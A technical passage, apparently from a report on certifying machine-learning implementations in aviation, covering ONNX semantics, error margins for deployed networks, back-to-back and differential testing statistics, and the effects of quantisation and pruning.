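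An object detector also draws a box around each object. Engineers score a box by its intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. Suppose the correct box is 100 by 100 pixels and the trained model draws one of 90 by 90 from the same corner. The ratio is 8,100/10,000, or 0.81. If the implementation can move the opposite corner by 5 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the box may shrink to 85 by 85 and the ratio to 0.72. A designer who counts a detection as correct only above 0.75 has to treat this one as lost when calculating the budget.

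Valot and colleagues derive this formula for cases where ε is smaller than the trained model's error in placing the corner. The most accurate boxes don't meet this condition, because a small movement can carry the corner past the correct position. For these boxes, engineers can calculate the ratio at both ends of the possible movement and use the lower value.

### How precisely the description fixes the calculation

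The margin limits how much the two versions may differ. The actual difference depends partly on how much the model description leaves open. Valot and colleagues label their four levels of detail SL0 (formulas), SL1 (number formats), SL2 (order of operations) and SL3 (hardware). In their toolchain, the exporter and the choice of number format determine SL1, the code generator determines SL2, and the compiler and processor determine SL3. If the two versions agree at a higher level, they differ less, so the trained model can run closer to its limits.

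ONNX, the format chosen for the description, provides most of SL0 but falls short of SL1, because it records the number type of each array but leaves out-of-range results undefined. For floating-point numbers, an implementer can follow IEEE 754, which defines these cases. Integer arithmetic has no equivalent standard, so two code generators may handle the same overflow differently.

ONNX also leaves SL2 open. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the format does not necessarily require a specific order of arithmetic, so one ONNX file can give inconsistent results on different platforms. The operators' formulas can also change between releases. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counted 18 versions of the operator set, with 149 additions and 217 updates. A file is therefore ambiguous without the version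 number of its operators. As *TorchLean* (2026) notes, most tools that prove properties of networks read the exported file and interpret its operators outside the training framework, so a proof may concern a slightly different function from the one engineers trained.

### An earlier attempt with NNEF

Gauffriau and colleagues chose another format, NNEF (Neural Network Exchange Format), because it has a public specification and describes a network in readable text that a reviewer can trace the code to. Their example of why precision is needed is max pooling, an operation that divides an image into small windows and keeps the largest value in each.

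Keras and PyTorch both let the user pad the edges of the image so that the windows fit, but Keras's "same" setting adds cells only on the right and at the bottom, whereas PyTorch adds them equally on opposite sides. For example, suppose a row holds the values 2, 7 and 4, and each window covers two cells. Keras pads the right end and forms the windows (2, 7) and (4, pad), whose maxima are 7 and 4. PyTorch, with a padding of one, forms (pad, 2) and (7, 4), whose maxima are 2 and 7. Both outputs have two values, so a check of array sizes would not reveal the difference. To convert one into the other correctly, an engineer has to add a separate padding step. NNEF avoids the confusion by listing the padding on every side.

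NNEF does not formally specify the order in which a computer may run the layers, so Gauffriau and colleagues specified it with Petri nets. In a Petri net, tokens mark the results that are ready, and an operation can run once all its inputs have tokens. The net describes every valid order, even when engineers spread the layers over several processors. It does not specify the order of additions within a layer, so it does not fully reach SL2.

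They tested the approach on an Nvidia Xavier board with a small network split into three items. When they delayed one branch by a second, the board ran the other branch first, which the net still allowed. They compared the outputs with those of a PyTorch version on 100 random inputs and found an average error of about 0.0000001. Typical rounding differences were therefore tiny, but an average can hide a larger difference on one input. They wrote both programs from the same NNEF description, so comparing them could not reveal a mistake in that description.

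### A safety profile for ONNX

NNEF has few users and few tools, as Gauffriau and colleagues acknowledge. Their research programme in Toulouse began with NNEF, and some of its members now contribute to a safety profile for ONNX, according to *Objectives of the chair*, a web page from ANITI, the programme's host institute. The profile, called SONNX, is meant to give ONNX models a precise enough meaning for critical systems. IRT Saint Exupéry, a French research institute, leads the SONNX working group jointly with Airbus, according to the institute's internship notice, *Offre de stage* (2025). In a 2026 conference talk, *SONNX*, Jenn says the aim is to meet industrial and safety requirements without diverging from the ONNX standard.

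The group specifies each operator first in words, formulas and examples, and then in Why3, a language for writing programs together with proofs that a computer can check. SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a public code repository, contains two Why3 versions of each operator it covers. The abstract version gives the mathematics. The concrete version is a step-by-step program, with a proof that it conforms to the abstract version, and a tool translates it into C. The C code would bring the description of those operators close to SL2, because it sets out their operations in sequence.

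A second line of work concerns whole networks. Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, a member company's announcement of its own research, describes a formal account of ONNX graphs that allows several orders of execution, and an implementation proven to be deterministic and correct. The company proposes testing faster implementations against the verified code. These tests would show whether an implementation follows its description, but detecting an error in the description itself, such as wrong padding written by an exporter, would require comparing the description with the trained model.

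SONNX is not ready to serve as the standard form of a model description. Its repository covers only some operators. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) write that ONNX still has no formal semantics and that the working group, formed in 2024, has announced no release date. DATE's *Performance first, trust later*, another 2026 conference abstract, reports that the open-source deployment tool Aidge is already adopting the profile. For now, developers who use ONNX have to write down the missing details themselves or show that the discrepancies stay within a margin.

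### Two helicopter networks

Valot and colleagues tried their method on two Keras models that use 32-bit floating-point numbers, their aircraft-weight estimator and a network that estimates the loads on a helicopter. The weight estimator takes 20 measurements at each of 16 time steps and passes them through three recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to another. The loads model has three ordinary layers with ReLU units. They verified the weight estimator on 4,288 samples and the loads model on 2,000.

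Besides the largest error, the mean absolute error and the bias, they set limits on several other metrics. The mean squared error averages the squares of the errors, and the error variance measures their spread around the bias. The mean percentage error averages each error as a fraction of the correct answer. R² compares the mean squared error with V, the variance of the correct answers:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/V

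R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that always predicts the average answer. The explained variance score has the same form but uses the error variance instead of the mean squared error. The table gives the trained model's result, the designer's limit and the published margin for each metric.

| Metric | Weight: result | Limit | Margin | Loads: result | Limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
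| Largest error | 0.55 | ≤ 1.0 | 0.44 | – | – | – |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | ≤ 0.07 | 0.017 | 0.033 | ≤ 0.06 | 0.026 |
| Mean squared error | 0.005 | ≤ 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.002 | ≤ 0.01 | 0.088 |
| Mean percentage error (as a fraction) | 0.079 | ≤ 0.09 | 0.009 | – | – | – |
| R² | 0.841 | ≥ 0.83 | 0.008 | 0.821 | ≥ 0.8 | 0.015 |
| Explained variance | 0.849 | ≥ 0.83 | 0.013 | 0.821 | ≥ 0.8 | 0.015 |
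| Error variance | 0.005 | ≤ 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.002 | ≤ 0.01 | 0.088 |
| Bias (size) | 0.017 | ≤ 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.0003 | ≤ 0.03 | 0.029 |

For the weight estimator, R² has the smallest margin, at 0.008. For the loads model, R² and explained variance share the smallest margin, at 0.015.

The team then built several implementations of each model. They compiled 32-bit C code for the embedded PowerPC processor, without compiler optimisation. They also ran the models in other number formats on an Intel server, using a modified version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX models. FP16 and BF16 are 16-bit floating-point formats, but FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits and BF16 only 8. The INT formats are quantised integers with the stated number of bits. For each implementation, the team recorded the largest discrepancy on the test samples.

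| Format and platform | Weight: largest discrepancy | Verdict | Loads: largest discrepancy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, server | 0.0000006 | pass | – | – |
| FP32, server | 0.0000007 | pass | 0.0000003 | pass |
| FP32, PowerPC | 0.0000007 | pass | 0.0000007 | pass |
| FP16, server | 0.003 | pass | 0.002 | pass |
| BF16, server | 0.02 | fail | 0.01 | fail |
| INT16, server | 0.0004 | pass | 0.002 | pass |
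| INT14, server | 0.002 | pass | 0.01 | fail |
| INT12, server | 0.02 | fail | 0.03 | fail |
| INT10, server | 0.03 | fail | 0.1 | fail |

The loads model passed on the PowerPC with both of the code generators that the team used for it, onnx2c and ACETONE.

Moving to the aircraft-type processor had almost no effect at 32 bits, where the discrepancy stayed below one millionth. Using 64 bits hardly brought the weight estimator closer to the trained model, probably because the trained model rounds to 32 bits and a more accurate calculation does not reproduce that rounding. The results with fewer than 32 bits all come from the server, so they measure the effect of the number format but not how low-precision code would behave on the PowerPC.

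### An error in the squared-error budget

The margins that decide these verdicts come from R², which depends on the mean squared error, and the published formula for the mean squared error is not valid in general. Write δ for the trained model's error on a sample and e for the discrepancy. The implemented model's squared error is then

(δ + e)² = δ² + 2eδ + e²

Averaged over the samples, δ² gives the trained model's mean squared error and e² is at most ε². The remaining term is twice the average of e × δ. In their appendix, Valot and colleagues limit this average to ε times the size of the trained model's bias, which makes the budget

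g = ε² + 2ε × |bias|

The limit is correct if the implementation shifts every output by the same amount, but it can fail when the discrepancies vary. Suppose the trained model's errors on two samples are +0.05 and −0.05, and the discrepancies are +0.01 and −0.01. The bias is 0, so the formula limits the rise in mean squared error to 0.01², or 0.0001. But the errors grow to +0.06 and −0.06, which raises the mean squared error from 0.0025 to 0.0036. This increase of 0.0011 is eleven times the limit.

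Positive and negative errors cancel in the bias, but a discrepancy can enlarge both. The general bound therefore needs the mean absolute error:

g = ε² + 2ε × (mean absolute error)

This bound is also tight, because the increase reaches it when every discrepancy has size ε and pushes the output away from the correct answer. The formulas for R², variance and explained variance contain the same mistake. For the last two, the correct quantity is the average distance of the errors from their bias.

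Using the mean absolute error instead of the bias cuts the published margins by more than half. For the weight estimator, V is about 0.005/(1 − 0.841), or 0.0314. R² can fall by 0.011 before it reaches the limit, so the mean squared error can rise by 0.011 × 0.0314, or about 0.00035. Setting ε² + 2ε × 0.017 equal to 0.00035, where 0.017 is the bias, gives the published margin of 0.008. Replacing the bias with the mean absolute error of 0.053 gives about 0.003. For the loads model, which has almost no bias, the same change reduces the margin from 0.015 to about 0.0034.

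Under the smaller margins, every format that failed before still fails, and all those that passed still clearly pass except FP16 on the weight estimator. Its discrepancy of 0.003 only just meets the new margin, and the published figures have too few digits to confirm that it passes.

The smaller margin may also explain an oddity in the results for the loads model. The team rejected BF16 and INT14 against a margin of 0.015, although the largest discrepancy for each was only 0.01. A margin of 0.0034 would reject both, but the paper gives no sign that the team used it. Alternatively, the paper may have truncated the discrepancies rather than rounded them, as it seems to have done with several margins. For example, the bias margin for the loads model should be 0.03 − 0.0003, or 0.0297, but appears as 0.029. A truncated discrepancy of 0.01 could stand for any value up to 0.02, so both formats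 could have exceeded 0.015.

In the derivation of the percentage margin, ε is a fraction of the trained model's output, whereas the other margins are absolute amounts. The estimator's mean absolute error of 0.053 and mean percentage error of 0.079 suggest typical outputs of around 0.7. For an output of that size, an absolute discrepancy of 0.008 is a relative discrepancy of about 0.011, which exceeds the percentage margin of 0.009. An absolute margin of 0.008 would therefore not have guaranteed the percentage limit, even if the formula for R² had been right.

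These corrected margins describe the worst case. Rounding errors are often a mix of positive and negative and partly cancel, so a real implementation with discrepancies of 0.005 might still meet every limit. Engineers could check this by calculating the implemented model's R² on the test samples, but the size of the discrepancies alone would not guarantee that the implementation meets the limits.

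### From test samples to new inputs

A margin ε is most useful if it holds at every input in the operational design domain, because the implemented model's mean absolute error over all possible data is then at most ε higher than the trained model's. For example, if a generalisation bound limits the trained model's error on new data to 0.06, a margin of 0.003 limits the implemented model's error to 0.063. This argument would fill the gap in EASA's objectives for generalisation on the target without a new statistical analysis.

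Stability carries over in a similar way. Suppose a small disturbance changes the trained model's output by at most s. The implemented model may differ from the trained model by up to ε before the disturbance and by up to ε in the opposite direction after it, so its output changes by at most s + 2ε. This holds only if the margin also covers the disturbed inputs.

For simplicity, Valot and colleagues measured discrepancies only on the test samples. Engineers know the correct answers for those samples and can calculate every metric for the implemented model directly, so the margin adds little information there. The margin's practical advantage is that engineers can also compare the two versions on unlabelled recorded flight data. The team argues that EASA's objective IMP-08, which uses the test data set, may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for verifying an implementation. They suggest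 that future work could prove the margin mathematically or bound the probability that the discrepancy on an input exceeds it.

A bound on the probability of exceeding the margin would need a further condition, because a rare discrepancy could be any size. If the software confines both models' outputs to a range of width W, and the discrepancy exceeds the margin ε on a fraction p of inputs, the mean absolute error rises by at most ε + pW. With a margin of 0.003, a width of 1 and one exception in 5,000 inputs, the increase is at most 0.0032. Even with the mean error bounded this way, the largest error may exceed its limit, because the discrepancy on an exceptional input could be as large as 1.

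### When a margin is too wide to reveal a fault

A margin that protects performance can be far too wide to detect added behaviour. The 32-bit weight estimator differed from the trained model by at most 0.0000007 on the test samples, and even the corrected margin of about 0.003 is more than 4,000 times larger. A conversion fault that moved some outputs by 0.002 would stay within that margin. The model would still meet its performance limits, but the change in its outputs would come from neither its requirements nor ordinary rounding.

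The margin also depends on the quality of the trained model, because a model that comfortably beats its limits leaves more room for implementation error. Better training can therefore make a faulty implementation easier to accept. To avoid this, an applicant can set a second, much lower threshold based on the rounding expected from the number format. An implementation whose error exceeds the lower threshold but stays within the margin can still meet its performance limits, but engineers should find the cause of the discrepancy before accepting the implementation.

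## What tests on the target hardware can show

Engineers measure discrepancies with a back-to-back test, running both versions of a model on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The trained model's output serves as the reference, so the test needs no labels. An accuracy test on the target, such as the one EASA asks for in IMP-08, can use only inputs whose correct answers are known. A back-to-back test can also use unlabelled sensor recordings and artificial inputs, so it can cover far more cases.

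### Running a back-to-back test

Engineers should choose the inputs before they see any results. They need a random sample of operating conditions to estimate how often the two versions will differ in service. They can also pick inputs that are likely to expose faults, but they cannot use those results to estimate how common the faults are. A thorough test includes both kinds of input, with the results reported separately.

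The original network and its converted version must receive exactly the same input values. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) compared five PyTorch networks with versions made by four conversion tools. Rane prepared each input once and gave every version the same array, bit for bit. Otherwise, two image-resizing routines could have produced slightly different inputs, and the resulting differences in output would have looked like conversion errors.

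A test that gives both implementations the same prepared inputs skips the code that prepares inputs on the target. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) requires the aircraft software to rescale each of 14 flight parameters to a number between 0 and 1. With an altitude range of 0 to 6,000 metres, 3,000 metres becomes 0.5. If a programmer entered 5,000 metres as the upper limit, the software would produce 0.6, but a test that supplied the rescaled numbers would never run the faulty line. Engineers therefore need a second comparison that starts from raw sensor readings.

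Engineers also need to know whether the trained model itself gives consistent results. When Rane ran the PyTorch networks again, the outputs were identical to the last bit. Changing the batch size, the number of threads or the PyTorch release altered no decisions, and neither did moving to a GPU at full 32-bit precision. Rane could therefore attribute any changed decision to the conversion. Engineers can check that the comparison is sensitive enough by altering a weight on purpose and confirming that the comparison detects the change.

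Engineers then choose the tolerance. For a numerical output, they can use both the error margin and a much lower threshold based on expected rounding. For a classifier, they can also count changed decisions. Valot and colleagues chose the strictest tolerance, zero, for their 2026 version of the weight estimator, although they had earlier described exact replication as very costly. Their new design replaces functions based on the exponential with clamps, which limit values to a fixed range. They made this change to save computing time and keep intermediate results in range, but it should also make exact agreement easier, because numerical libraries approximate the exponential in different ways.

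Finally, engineers explain each discrepancy. One of Rane's TensorRT conversions changed 9 of 7,854 decisions by an image classifier. By default, TensorRT allows a less precise number format for matrix arithmetic. When that option was turned off, all 7,854 decisions matched. A good standard for an explanation is that removing the suspected cause removes the discrepancy.

Comparing overall accuracy is not enough, because it can hide changes in individual decisions. In Rane's test, an 8-bit version of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changed about 320 of the original's decisions, or 4.07 percent. It corrected 102 errors and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. The other 104 or so changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

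The result applies only to the build engineers tested. Tools for 8-bit conversion often choose their number ranges from a small set of calibration inputs. Rane built the 8-bit ResNet-50 twice with the same tool and different calibration inputs, and the two builds disagreed on 3.44 percent of images. Rane also ran two phone-oriented tools on ordinary PC processors and warns that phone processors may round differently. For an aircraft, engineers should test the exact file they will install, on the processor that will run it.

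### From agreement on samples to errors on new inputs

A back-to-back test can support a claim about generalisation. Suppose a classifier's trained version has a true error rate of e₁ on new inputs, its implemented version has a rate of e₂, and d is the probability that they give different answers. On any input where exactly one version is wrong, the answers must differ. The two error rates therefore differ by at most d:

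|e₂ − e₁| ≤ d

Engineers cannot observe d directly, but they can bound it. If they test n independent random inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement at all is (1 − d)ⁿ. When this chance is below 5 percent, a test without disagreements rules out that value of d with 95 percent confidence. Setting (1 − d)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

d ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Valot and colleagues tested their first weight estimator on 4,288 samples, which gives an upper bound of 0.07 percent on the disagreement rate. The estimator outputs a number rather than a class, so a disagreement here means a discrepancy above the tolerance. In Rane's study, 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision changed no decisions. For image classifiers tested on 7,854 images, that result limits the disagreement rate to 0.04 percent.

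Comparing the implemented model's outputs with the trained model's gives a much tighter bound than a fresh accuracy test. As calculated earlier, 10,000 labelled test cases locate a model's true error rate to within about 1.6 percentage points with 99 percent confidence. If the two models agree on all of 10,000 inputs, implementation changed the error rate by at most 0.046 percentage points, at the same confidence. If a separate analysis limits the trained model's error rate to 2 percent, also with 99 percent confidence, then the implemented model's rate is at most 2.046 percent, with at least 98 percent confidence. This limit could supply the generalisation bound that EASA's objectives leave out for the implemented model.

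Engineers can still calculate a bound if they find a few disagreements. One disagreement in n inputs raises the 95 percent bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and three raise it to about 7.8/n. If engineers repair the cause of a disagreement, they need a new sample before they can claim 3/n again, just as they need fresh test data after reworking a model.

The number of test inputs needed grows in proportion to the strength of the claim. The 2026 weight estimator must produce each result in under a millisecond, while an image network on a small computer might take a tenth of a second. The table shows how long a test that finds no disagreements would take at each speed.

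| Disagreement rate to rule out | Inputs needed | At 1 millisecond each | At 0.1 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 seconds | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50 minutes | 3.5 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 35 days | 9.5 years |

### How narrow a fault random tests can find

The same arithmetic applies to an added function. Suppose translation adds a spike that covers one thousandth of the input range. A random test misses it with probability 0.999, so 1,000 independent tests all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. About 3,000 tests would reduce that probability to 0.05.

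When a model has many inputs, a fault can be rare even if it covers a sizeable part of each input's range. Suppose a fault appears only when six of the estimator's 14 flight parameters each lie in a particular tenth of their range. If the parameters varied independently and uniformly, one input in a million would trigger the fault, and engineers would need about 3 million tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

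Verifying average performance takes far fewer tests. Valot and colleagues require a 99 percent probability that each performance metric, taken over all possible data, lies within 5 percent of its value on the test data. For example, if the mean error on the test data is 3 percent of the maximum take-off weight, the mean error in service could be at most 3.15 percent. If the individual errors follow a bell curve, about 1,500 independent samples are enough to verify this. However, a test set large enough to verify the average may still be unlikely to include an input that triggers a one-in-a-million fault.

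### Independence, operating conditions and flight hours

The formula 3/n applies only if the n inputs are independent, and recorded data contain fewer independent inputs than files. Each input to the 2026 weight estimator covers 25 time steps, recorded twice a second during take-off. Two inputs that start half a second apart share 24 of their 25 steps, so a hundred inputs from one take-off may provide little more evidence than a single input.

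Video recorded at 30 frames per second on 28 one-hour flights contains about 3 million frames. If the two versions never disagree on any of them, treating the frames as independent gives an upper bound of one disagreement in a million frames. But frames from the same flight share their weather, lighting and camera. Treating each flight as one sample gives a much weaker result, which is that up to 10 percent of flights could contain a disagreement.

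The test sample must also match operating conditions. Suppose 1 percent of test inputs are from dusk, but 10 percent of the aircraft's inputs in service will be. If the versions disagree only at dusk, the disagreement rate in service will be ten times the rate in the test, and a bound of 0.0007 becomes 0.007. Engineers who know about the difference can correct for it, for example by testing more dusk inputs and computing a separate bound for them.

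Software on the aircraft can exclude some unfamiliar inputs. The 2026 estimator marks its output as invalid when an input falls outside the operational design domain. However, an input can be within all 14 permitted ranges and still be a combination that never occurred in the data. The design therefore includes a separate detector for such inputs, but the detector relies on unsupervised learning, which the draft ED-324 does not cover.

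Aviation safety targets are in failures per flight hour, whereas 3/n is a rate per input, so engineers also need to convert it to an hourly rate. A network that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If tests show that the versions disagree on at most one image in a million, there could still be 0.036 disagreements an hour, or one every 28 hours. For the most critical functions, such as flight control, the target is at most one failure in a billion hours. To show by random testing alone that disagreements are this rare, engineers would need about 10¹⁴ independent images, which would take over 300,000 years at ten a second.

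The comparison is harsher than most real cases, because a changed answer in one frame need not cause a failure, and the target applies to the whole function, which may include monitors and a backup. Still, random tests alone are not enough evidence for a critical function. The gap is smaller for functions that run rarely. If an estimator ran once per take-off, a bound of 0.0007 would mean at most seven disagreements per 10,000 take-offs.

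### Searching for disagreements

Engineers can look for differences between the original and converted models with little effort by testing inputs that are hard for the original model to classify, rather than random ones. From 2,000 training examples, Rane selected the 200 for which the original model's two most likely classes had the closest probabilities. These inputs revealed at least one changed decision in each of the 40 converted image models that altered at least 0.5 percent of decisions in the main test, and none in the 27 exact conversions. For one 8-bit ResNet-50, the decision changed on 51 of the 200 selected inputs, compared with 10 of 200 random inputs.

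Close calls are a good place to look for changed decisions when a conversion changes every score slightly, but they are less useful for finding a localised fault that produces a confident wrong answer. Rane had predicted that changed decisions would cluster among close calls for every 8-bit conversion of an image network, but the prediction failed for two networks that lost much of their accuracy in conversion.

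Engineers can also vary the operating conditions systematically. EASA asks for performance tests that cover every pair of conditions. A back-to-back test needs no labelled data, so engineers could extend this to combinations of three. If they divide each of the estimator's 14 parameters into five ranges, there are 45,500 such combinations. A single test covers 364 of them, so a carefully built set might cover them all with a few hundred tests. Testing every combination of all 14 parameters would take about 6 billion tests. Some combinations would be physically impossible, such as a high climb rate with the engines idle, and a disagreement there might not matter.

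Fuzzing automates the search by repeatedly altering an input and keeping the changes that look promising. *DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) starts with an image on which both versions agree and makes 1,000 noisy copies. It favours copies for which a model's two highest scores are close, combines their pixels, adds more noise and repeats until the versions disagree. When just 1 percent of a network's weights were shortened from 32 to 16 bits, it found disagreements for 82 to 95 percent of the starting images, depending on the network.

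The method also found disagreements after conversions that kept full precision and so should have changed nothing. It found them from 4 to 18 percent of starting images for TensorFlow Lite and from 85 to 100 percent for Apple's Core ML. These results come from 2019 software and small networks. They don't conflict with Rane's 34 conversions that changed no decisions, because Rane used natural images, whereas the fuzzer steers towards near-ties, where ordinary rounding can decide the answer. The largest score difference in Rane's exact conversions was 0.0045, so an image whose top two scores were within 0.009 of each other could have changed class without any fault in the converter. Engineers therefore need to check the size of a discrepancy before treating a changed answer as evidence of an unintended function.

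*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents DFLARE, a tool that uses a different search criterion. It keeps an altered image if the image increases the difference between the two versions' highest probabilities or produces a new pattern of outputs. DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image for all 21 pairs of models tested. On average it needed 25 trials, while DiffChaser needed more than 3,600. For three of these pairs, the ordinary test sets contained only 9, 5 and 62 disagreements in 10,000 images. Two versions that rarely disagree on natural data can therefore still disagree on a slightly altered copy of almost any image.

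Adversarial inputs created for a single model are a poor way to find differences between its original and compressed versions, because they usually fool both or neither. Tian and colleagues created such inputs for three original models and found that, on average, fewer than 19 in 10,000 made the two versions disagree.

Many of the images these tools produce contain noise that no camera would record. *DiverGet* (2022) restricts the search to distortions that occur naturally, and found disagreements between original and quantised models for 41 percent of image patches with one search method and 27 percent with another. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) searches among images produced by a generative network instead of altering pixels. It found four times as many disagreements as an earlier method in the same testing budget, and more of the images were valid inputs. A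 disagreement inside the operational design domain matters much more for a certification argument than one on an image of random noise.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the smaller the difference, the less likely a search is to find it in a fixed number of steps. *DeepXplore* (2017) includes an experiment with small networks trained on slightly different data. When the training sets differed by 10,000 examples, the search took 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. With a difference of 100 examples it took 616 steps, and with a difference of one example it found none in 1,000 steps.

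An isolated spike is even harder to find. DFLARE improves an input by following small increases in the difference between the versions' outputs. If translation adds a spike and the versions agree exactly everywhere else, a guided search has no increase to follow until it lands inside the spike by chance, so it does little better than random testing. Guided search works well for quantisation because quantisation disturbs outputs almost everywhere. Engineers also cannot use the inputs from a search in the formula 3/n, whatever the result, because the search does not draw them at random from operation.

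### How well engineers can judge their data

The statistical bounds depend on a sample that represents operating conditions. EASA commissioned the MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) research project to find practical ways to check this and other properties. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out between 2022 and 2024, using aviation cases such as speech recognition for air traffic control and aircraft damage detection.

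The MLEAP consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) identifies more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete (cover all the relevant conditions) and representative (contain them in realistic proportions). None of the methods the consortium tested could isolate even a subset of these factors, and all required expert analysis. The methods gave some useful information about tables and images, but none about recorded speech. An applicant who claims that a test sample matches operation is therefore relying partly on judgement, and the 95 percent confidence figure does not include the risk that this judgement is wrong.

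The partners also say the two aims conflict, because developers have to include extra examples of rare conditions for a model to learn them, and the data are then no longer in realistic proportions. The same happens when engineers add rare cases to a test set to test them properly. To estimate how often the versions will disagree in service, they then have to weight each condition by how often it occurs there.

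The MLEAP consortium found that mathematical bounds on the gap between a network's error on training data and its error on new data could be precise for networks of moderate size but were inconclusive for deep networks. The disagreement bound is more valuable as a result, because it does not depend on network size, but it limits only the change made by implementation, not the trained model's own error.

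The project offers less on implementation. The project's main objectives, as listed in EASA (2024), all concern the operating domain, data or learning. The consortium does recommend measuring performance again in the target environment and returning to the design phase if it drops substantially, but the 8-bit ResNet-50 would have passed that check.

### A proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying systems through statistical tests. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and define the disturbances a system must tolerate, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer would then estimate an upper bound on the system's failure probability, and the system would pass if the bound were low enough. The method treats the network as a black box, so engineers could apply it to the implemented model on the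 target hardware.

The estimate comes from two existing tools. RoMA makes many randomly disturbed copies of one input and records, for each copy, the highest score the network gives to any wrong class. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often a wrong class's score would cross a chosen threshold, even if none did in the sample. gRoMA repeats this for many correctly classified inputs from one class, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the average.

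Relying on the bell curve is the method's main weakness, because the scores around a spike in the network's output do not predict it. A sample that misses the spike can fit the curve perfectly and give a reassuring estimate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling may miss a narrow region of failures and so lead to an unsafe system being certified. They report that RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1 percent on small collision-avoidance networks. This accuracy is useful for common failures but cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a billion.

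Levy and Perl nevertheless use one in a billion as the limit in their example, an automatic braking system for cars. Hoeffding's inequality is badly suited to such small probabilities. Estimating a rate to within one in a billion with 99 percent confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ sampled inputs under this inequality. If a test found no failures, 4.6 billion inputs would be enough to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion. Levy and Perl also set the limit per hour of operation but compare it with a probability per disturbed image, and they don't state how many images the system processes in an hour. At ten images a second, the two figures differ by a factor of 36,000.

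The braking example is a proof of concept and contains no measurements from a real system. Levy and Perl list a full trial as future work, and note that a certificate would apply only to the disturbances the authority had defined. The certificate would also cover only a single model, so it would not distinguish failures the network learned from failures that implementation added. An engineer could distinguish them by applying the same disturbances to the network before and after implementation and counting how often the outputs differ.

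## Experiments on compression, number formats and hardware

Several researchers have each deployed a network in different ways and given every version the same inputs. If the trained weights also stay the same, any difference in the outputs must come from the deployment. Most of these experiments use image classifiers and public collections of photographs. They indicate which changes are usually harmless and which a developer has to check, but the percentages they report don't predict how an aircraft network would behave.

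### How quantisation and pruning change a network

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest point on a grid. Suppose the weights in one layer lie between −0.7 and 0.7, and an engineer wants to store them as 4-bit integers from −7 to 7. The distance between grid points, called the scale, is 0.7/7, or 0.1. Dividing a weight of 0.137 by the scale gives 1.37, which rounds to 1, so the network now calculates with 0.1 instead of 0.137. In general,

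q = round(w/s), and the network uses s × q in place of w

where w is the weight, s is the scale and q is the stored integer. With 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, the scale is about 0.0055 and the same weight becomes 25 steps, or 0.1378.

No weight moves by more than half a step, which is 0.05 with 4 bits and 0.0028 with 8. The largest weight sets the scale, so one unusually large weight widens the step for all the others. If the layer also contained a weight of 7, the 8-bit scale would be 0.055, and a weight of 0.137 would round to 0.11. Many tools reduce this problem by giving each channel, a group of weights within a layer, its own scale.

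Most 8-bit implementations also quantise activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Their range depends on the input, so the tool sets the scale from the activations it records on its calibration inputs. If the largest is 6, the integer 127 stands for 6. If a later input produces an activation of 9, that activation is also stored as 127, and the network treats it as 6. This error, called clipping, can be much larger than half a step. It is most likely on inputs unlike the calibration set, so calibrating without night images could make a network less accurate at night.

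Pruning sets weights to zero, usually those already closest to zero. If a layer has weights 0.137, −0.02, 0.45 and 0.01, pruning half of them this way leaves 0.137 and 0.45. Engineers often keep training the network as they prune, so almost every weight may change, and the result is closer to a new model than to a converted version of the old one.

### Losses that an average hides

Developers often judge a model by one overall score, which can stay high even when the model gets much worse in rare conditions. Suppose 2 percent of a runway detector's test images show dusk, and compression lowers its success rate on those images from 90 to 40 percent. Its overall success rate falls by only one percentage point. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), guidance for the European space industry, gives a rule of thumb for one overall score, F1, which combines the share of a model's detections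 that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. Under this rule, a score above 0.9 is very good, and developers should discard a model that scores below 0.8.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for uneven losses of this kind. For each type of compression, they trained 30 ResNet-50 networks and tested them on ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared the change in accuracy for each class with the overall average change. They also counted the images for which the compressed networks' most common answer differed from that of the uncompressed networks.

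| Version | Overall accuracy (%) | Classes with a significant change | Images with a different usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68 | – | – |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit integers throughout | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |

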